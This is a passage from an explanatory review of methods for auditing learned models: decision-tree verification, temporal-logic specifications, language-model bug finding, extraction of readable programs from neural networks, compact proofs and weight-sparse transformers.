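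Bastani and colleagues measured how a tree's size affects the time needed to check a simpler property, robustness. Robustness is how far the numbers that describe a situation can change before the tree might choose a different action. Their method checks each leaf that leads to a different action. It took under 3 seconds per situation for the tree with 769 nodes and 36 to 40 seconds for the one with 7,967. A tool for neural networks took 12 to 649 seconds on four situations and timed out after an hour on a fifth. That tool dates from 2017, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

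A tree small enough for a verifier may still be much too large for a person. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through VIPER's deep trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance, so some of their size may be unnecessary.

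### Someone still has to choose the property

A verifier can prove only the property it is given. Bastani and colleagues also trained trees to balance a pole on a moving cart. For one version of the task, a tree with a single test and two possible actions got a perfect score, and Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole would stay nearly upright. But the proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses a simplified, linear model of the physics, so a person has to decide whether it is good enough.

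In another version, the researchers wanted the system to be stable, meaning that the cart and pole would settle at their target position. A tree with a perfect score failed this requirement, and so did the network it imitated. A perfect score only required the pole to stay above a certain height. A proof that the pole stayed up would have been correct, but it would not have shown whether the system would settle.

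A second repair in the simple Pong game shows the same problem. The researchers made the paddle one unit longer instead of changing the tree, then used Z3 to prove that the original tree never loses with the longer paddle. This counts as a repair only if someone is free to change the paddle. For the original Pong, the researchers couldn't prove that their tree never loses because they didn't have the equations that govern the game.

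The property is often much shorter than the program, so verification can save people a lot of reading. For example, "The paddle never misses the ball" is one sentence, while the tree may have hundreds of nodes. But writing a property in temporal logic takes the same skill that participants in the STL studies lacked, which is thinking of unwanted behaviour that the formula allows.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) proposes a method in which a person sees example runs of a system and says whether each is acceptable. After each answer, the software discards every candidate formula that conflicts with it. If each answer removed half of the candidates, 20 answers would be enough to choose one formula from a million.

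Judging single runs may well be easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from another study, in which people decided whether a particular run satisfied a temporal-logic formula. These people did better than the participants in Siu and colleagues' own experiment, but they had experience with temporal logic or were studying it, and they had only two answers to choose from. The method also depends on correct answers, since one mistake could discard the formula the person wanted.

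### When the auditor is a language model

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 used language models instead of people to look for faults. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), models reviewed Python functions that each contained one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early, in every run. Without a specification, detection rates for bugs that took subject knowledge to find ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function. One function used the wrong method to estimate values between known interest rates, and every review of it raised a different objection and concluded that the code was correct.

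Five functions per experiment are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. But the example shows that some faults can't be found from a program's text alone. If the code correctly carries out the wrong method, the reader has to know which method was wanted to notice the fault, and shortening the code doesn't provide that information.

*Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) found that models had more trouble locating all the faulty lines in a file when there were more of them. On one collection of bugs from real projects, they almost never found them all when there were four or more, even with a bug report. These results are about the number of faulty lines, not the length of the program.

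Tests don't remove the need for human judgement either. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), language models wrote tests for generated Python functions. Even when the models were given a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults, their tests caught at most about 30% of the faults. The study kept only the hardest faults, so the rate would probably be higher for ordinary ones. A test can also use an input that triggers a fault and still miss it if the test's expected answer is wrong, so people have to check the expected answers too.

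The clearest evidence that small size helps with auditing comes from machine verification, where a tree with a tenth as many nodes took less than a tenth of the time to check. People found a visible model's outputs easier to predict when the model was small, which should help them check a single case by hand. Small size had no clear effect on whether they noticed the model's large mistakes or correctly judged a temporal-logic formula. It is still unclear whether it helps people repair learned programs, because the Karel study didn't vary length. Researchers could test this by planting the same fault in short and long programs that behave identically, then asking people to find and fix it without running the code.

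## Can a neural network be replaced by a program short enough to read?

Bastani and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate neural networks so that software could check the trees. A more ambitious proposal is to train a network on a task, extract a program with the same behaviour, and audit the program. People could then read the program and prove things about it.

How closely the program must match the network depends on which of the two people run. Reading the program is an audit of the system in use if the program has replaced the network, but if people keep running the network, the audit misses any behaviour that differs between the two.

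### From hidden states to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction with a system called MIPS. It works on recurrent neural networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a hidden state, a set of numbers that carries information from one item to the next. If x is the current item, h the hidden state and y the output, then

new h = f(old h, x) and y = g(new h),

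where f and g are small neural networks. MIPS turns them into code in four steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes and look for the smallest that gets every test answer right.
2. Simplify its weights. Many sets of weights produce the same behaviour, and training picks one that looks random. MIPS converts the weights to a standard form and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Make the hidden state discrete. MIPS records the hidden states on many examples and looks for clusters. Four clusters can stand for two bits, and evenly spaced ones for whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5 apart, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
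4. Find simple formulas for f and g, which are now lookup tables, and put the formulas into a Python template.

For a network that had learned to add binary numbers, MIPS produced a program whose loop amounts to this:

```
for i in range(10):
    y = s[i] ^ t[i] ^ b
    b = s[i] + t[i] + b > 1
    ys.append(y)
```

Here `s[i]` and `t[i]` are the current digits of the two numbers, y is the digit of the answer, and `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The variable b is the carry. It isn't labeled as such in the code, but someone who remembers column addition could work it out. Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing the network on examples could not have shown.

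Another network learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. With simplified weights, MIPS produced these updates:

```
next_a = x
next_b = a
next_c = b
next_d = c
next_e = d
```

The output is the sum of the five variables after the update. Without the simplification step, MIPS produced these:

```
next_a = -b + c + 190
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
next_c = b - e + 8
next_d = -b + e - x + 472
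next_e = a + b - e - 187
```

The variables now start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and the output is 483 − d. Both programs have 14 lines and are correct. Each variable in the clear version holds one of the last five numbers, while most variables in the other hold mixtures of several. These mixtures are as awkward as the swapped displacements in the evolved robot grammar, though here software could fix them.

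MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Each task was to turn one or two lists of 10 or 20 whole numbers into a new list, for instance by keeping a running total or simulating an object on a spring. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped any task that the networks failed to learn perfectly, so in the 30 failures, MIPS could not extract a program from a network that had learned the task. In some, the hidden states were too noisy to form clean clusters. In others, such as finding the most common number so far, the network stored information in continuous quantities. The networks were tiny, with at most 81 numbers in the hidden state, and 16 tasks needed only one.

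### Extracting code from transformers

Today's language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to fetch information from other positions in the text. A transformer usually stores many features in overlapping combinations of the same numbers, which makes its parts hard to translate into code. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) avoid this by designing the Discrete Transformer, which keeps each internal number as a separate variable. Its attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another, and small sub-networks each combine two numbers. During training, each choice of which number to use starts as a blend of the options and gradually narrows to one.

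To extract a program, the researchers' software checks whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. Symbolic regression then finds a formula for each sub-network. Finally, the software works backwards from the output and keeps only the parts that contribute to it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 29 tasks, mostly from the MIPS benchmark. They left out tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express. Of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs reached 100% accuracy on 20, to the nearest percentage point. Accuracy was 67% on dividing binary numbers by 3 and 2% on simulating an object in a magnetic field. It was 99% on binary addition, a failure that a few spot checks could easily miss. The programs made only small errors on the other five tasks, which involve continuous quantities that MIPS can't handle.

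The researchers measured program length on three tasks: adding the last two numbers, finding whether their sum is odd, and simulating a spring. The smallest networks that could do these tasks produced programs of 22 to 31 lines. Networks with three or four layers produced programs of 52 to 124 lines for the same tasks, because several parts of each network did the same job and the programs kept that redundancy. A penalty on the output weights reduced one program for adding two numbers from 78 lines to 22.

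Some of the short programs are still obscure. This is the main part of one that takes two bits, V0 and V1, without a term too small to matter:

```
V5 = (3.28 * (V0 - 0.49) / (V1 - 0.52) - 3.06) * 0.19
output = 0.49 * V1 + 0.48 * V0 + 0.40 * V5
```

The output is about 1 if both bits are 1, and about 0 otherwise, so the program computes "and". The product V0 × V1 would do the same, but ordinary algebra can't reduce the program to it, because the two formulas agree only when the inputs are 0 or 1.

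Changing a network can make the program extracted from it clearer. One network normally used arithmetic to find the larger of two numbers. When Zhang and colleagues removed its arithmetic sub-networks, it learned to copy the larger number instead, and the extracted code used a ready-made maximum function.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts programs from small transformers with a standard design. RASP is a small programming language whose instructions match what transformer layers can compute. The paper reports that the extracted programs are often short and readable, at least for networks that can handle inputs longer than those in their training data. These networks were trained only on algorithmic tasks and artificial languages.

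### Formulas for parts of a network

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) replaces one part of a network at a time. Its software records the part's inputs and outputs while the network runs, searches for formulas that fit them, and can then replace the part with a chosen formula.

Replacing a neural network with a readable program has worked well in physics. People designed one kind of network to predict how particles move, with a single part that had to learn the force between each pair. Software then searched for a formula to match that part. It recovered the correct force law in all four systems tested, including springs and electric charges, but the same search failed on the raw data.

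A formula can also work better than the part it replaces. In a network trained on a single trajectory of a chaotic system, replacing the central part with formulas reduced the average error over 200 new trajectories. This helps people who use the new version, but an auditor who reads the formulas to learn about the original network would miss some of its mistakes.

The formulas for language models are harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights, to multiply three-digit numbers, and fitted a formula to its answers. In place of x₀ × x₁, the software chose

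x₁ × (x₀ + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)).

For 200 × 300, this gives about 60,010. The correct formula was also among the candidates, but this one scored better under the software's rule for balancing accuracy against size. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model mostly multiplies correctly, with some systematic errors. But the sine of a whole number in the hundreds varies almost at random from one number to the next, so the sine term may just fit the particular mistakes in the data, and it isn't evidence that the model computes a sine.

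They also replaced blocks of weights inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers, mainly to make it faster. They compressed each block's input to 32 numbers and its output to eight, then fitted eight formulas. Replacing one block raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.44. Replacing four raised it by up to 3. Most of the increase came from the compression rather than the formulas. Like the features in the Ms. Pac-Man tree, the 32 numbers have no agreed meaning, and the rest of the model still consists of weights.

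### Networks made of logic gates

In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) train a kind of network that is closer to a program than an ordinary neural network is. It applies yes-or-no tests to the input, such as whether a measurement is above a threshold, combines the results in pairs with operations like "and" and "or", and counts votes for each possible conclusion. Such networks are hard to train, so Suh and Jha use an ordinary neural network as a teacher. The logic network learns from both the correct answers and the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible conclusion.

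Suh and Jha tried four versions of this method on 20 data sets. On 16 of them, even the best version was less accurate than the teacher. In recognising letters, the logic network was 75% accurate and the teacher 97%, but on heart disease data the logic network did better (87% compared with 84%). They measured each network's accuracy but not how often the two agreed, so the results don't show how faithful the logic networks are.

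In the version where the teacher guided only the choice of logical operations, the networks used between 9 and 874 operations, and more than 100 on eight of the data sets. Slack and colleagues suggested that people may struggle with models above about 100 operations, although logical operations may be easier to follow than the multiplications in their study.

Suh and Jha trace one prediction by hand, for a patient with hepatitis C. The network counted eight votes for disease and seven for health. Suh and Jha explain the result by three blood tests, which showed ALP above 40.62, AST below 55.09 and GGT below about 36. This explanation leaves out the seven votes for health, so a reader wouldn't learn how close the decision was. Liver disease usually raises AST and GGT, so a doctor might ask why low values count towards it. Because the network's rules are visible, the doctor could at least notice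 this discrepancy.

### How much behaviour can an explanation lose?

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, describe the trade between brevity and faithfulness in terms of description length. To communicate a network's behaviour, one needs

length of the explanation + length of the corrections to it.

This is minimum description length again, applied to a network instead of data. Unlike most data, a trained network contains no noise, since researchers have all its weights and can compute exactly what it does. Gauderis and colleagues therefore propose looking for the simplest explanation that loses no more than a set amount of the network's behaviour. This limit applies to every part of the network as well as its final output, so the explanation describes how the network reaches its answers.

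Suppose a 100-line program always matches a network that adds binary numbers, and a 20-line program matches it on 99% of test inputs. If the program may differ from the network on up to 1% of test inputs, the 20-line program is the better choice because it is shorter. If the limit is 0.1%, only the 100-line program is accurate enough. The choice also depends on the test inputs. The short program might fail only when a carry runs through many columns, which is rare in random sums, but an auditor would want to check those cases.

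Gauderis and colleagues accept that the length of an explanation depends on the reader's goals, knowledge and abilities. They divide the explanation into a description of the network's parts and connections, whose length a computer can minimise, and an account of how those parts relate to ideas the reader already has, whose length is subjective. Shortening the description helps only if it saves at least as much as it adds to the account. The two-line formula for "and" shows how a short description can fail to help, because its few symbols don't correspond to any idea a reader is likely to have.

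They hope that shorter programs will usually be easier for people to understand, because a successful network may often use regularities that people use too. Their argument is purely theoretical, and they note that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which human readers don't have.

### Testing an explanation with a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to test explanations without human readers. They use an explanation of a network to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain level. They measure the proof's length by the number of calculations needed to check it against the network's weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

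Researchers trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and about 8,300 weights, and on average they were right 99.92% of the time. One sentence can explain how the network does this: it attends much more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
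|---|---|---|
| Try every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The network has 16.8 million possible inputs. The proof in the middle row relies on the finding that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks the network's parts separately and considers only lists with at most three different numbers.

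The network may be right more often than the guaranteed 70.2%, because the explanation ignores small irregularities in the weights and the proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. With more parts, this worst case can grow quickly even if the actual errors stay small, which Gross and colleagues identify as a key obstacle. They also found some evidence that more faithful explanations lose less of the guarantee as the proof gets shorter.

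Although nobody would read two million calculations, a person can read the one-sentence explanation and use the proof to judge how much of the network's performance it accounts for.

### Small circuits inside a network

Another approach is to make the network itself easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained at OpenAI to predict Python code, with most of their weights forced to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task on its own. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

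One task was to end a piece of text with the same type of quotation mark that began it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One node detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies its type to the end of the text.

A circuit with 7 nodes and 4 connections determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and predicted that the network would then leave out the second bracket. The complete network made this mistake, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. The extraction proposal is meant to make this kind of audit possible, with people reading a small part of a network to predict faults in the whole.

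However, the researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, even though they had chosen ones that looked simple, and they removed some unnecessary parts by hand. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". A circuit also explains only one task. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them.

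*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, unlike in ordinary networks. In Lipton's terms, this makes the networks more decomposable but not simulatable, because nobody could work through millions of weights by hand, even if each one were clear.

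Gao and colleagues at least checked their understanding by predicting a failure. The papers on MIPS, the Discrete Transformer, SymTorch and the logic networks measured accuracy and, in some cases, size. Their claims that the results were readable relied on the researchers' own judgement. None of them tested other people on the extracted programs.

Even the largest of these networks are far less capable than the best models. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep circuits interpretable in networks with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the best models, because sparse networks are so inefficient to train and run. The researchers have therefore begun to train sparse networks alongside existing ordinary ones, with connections that translate between the two, but the results are preliminary.
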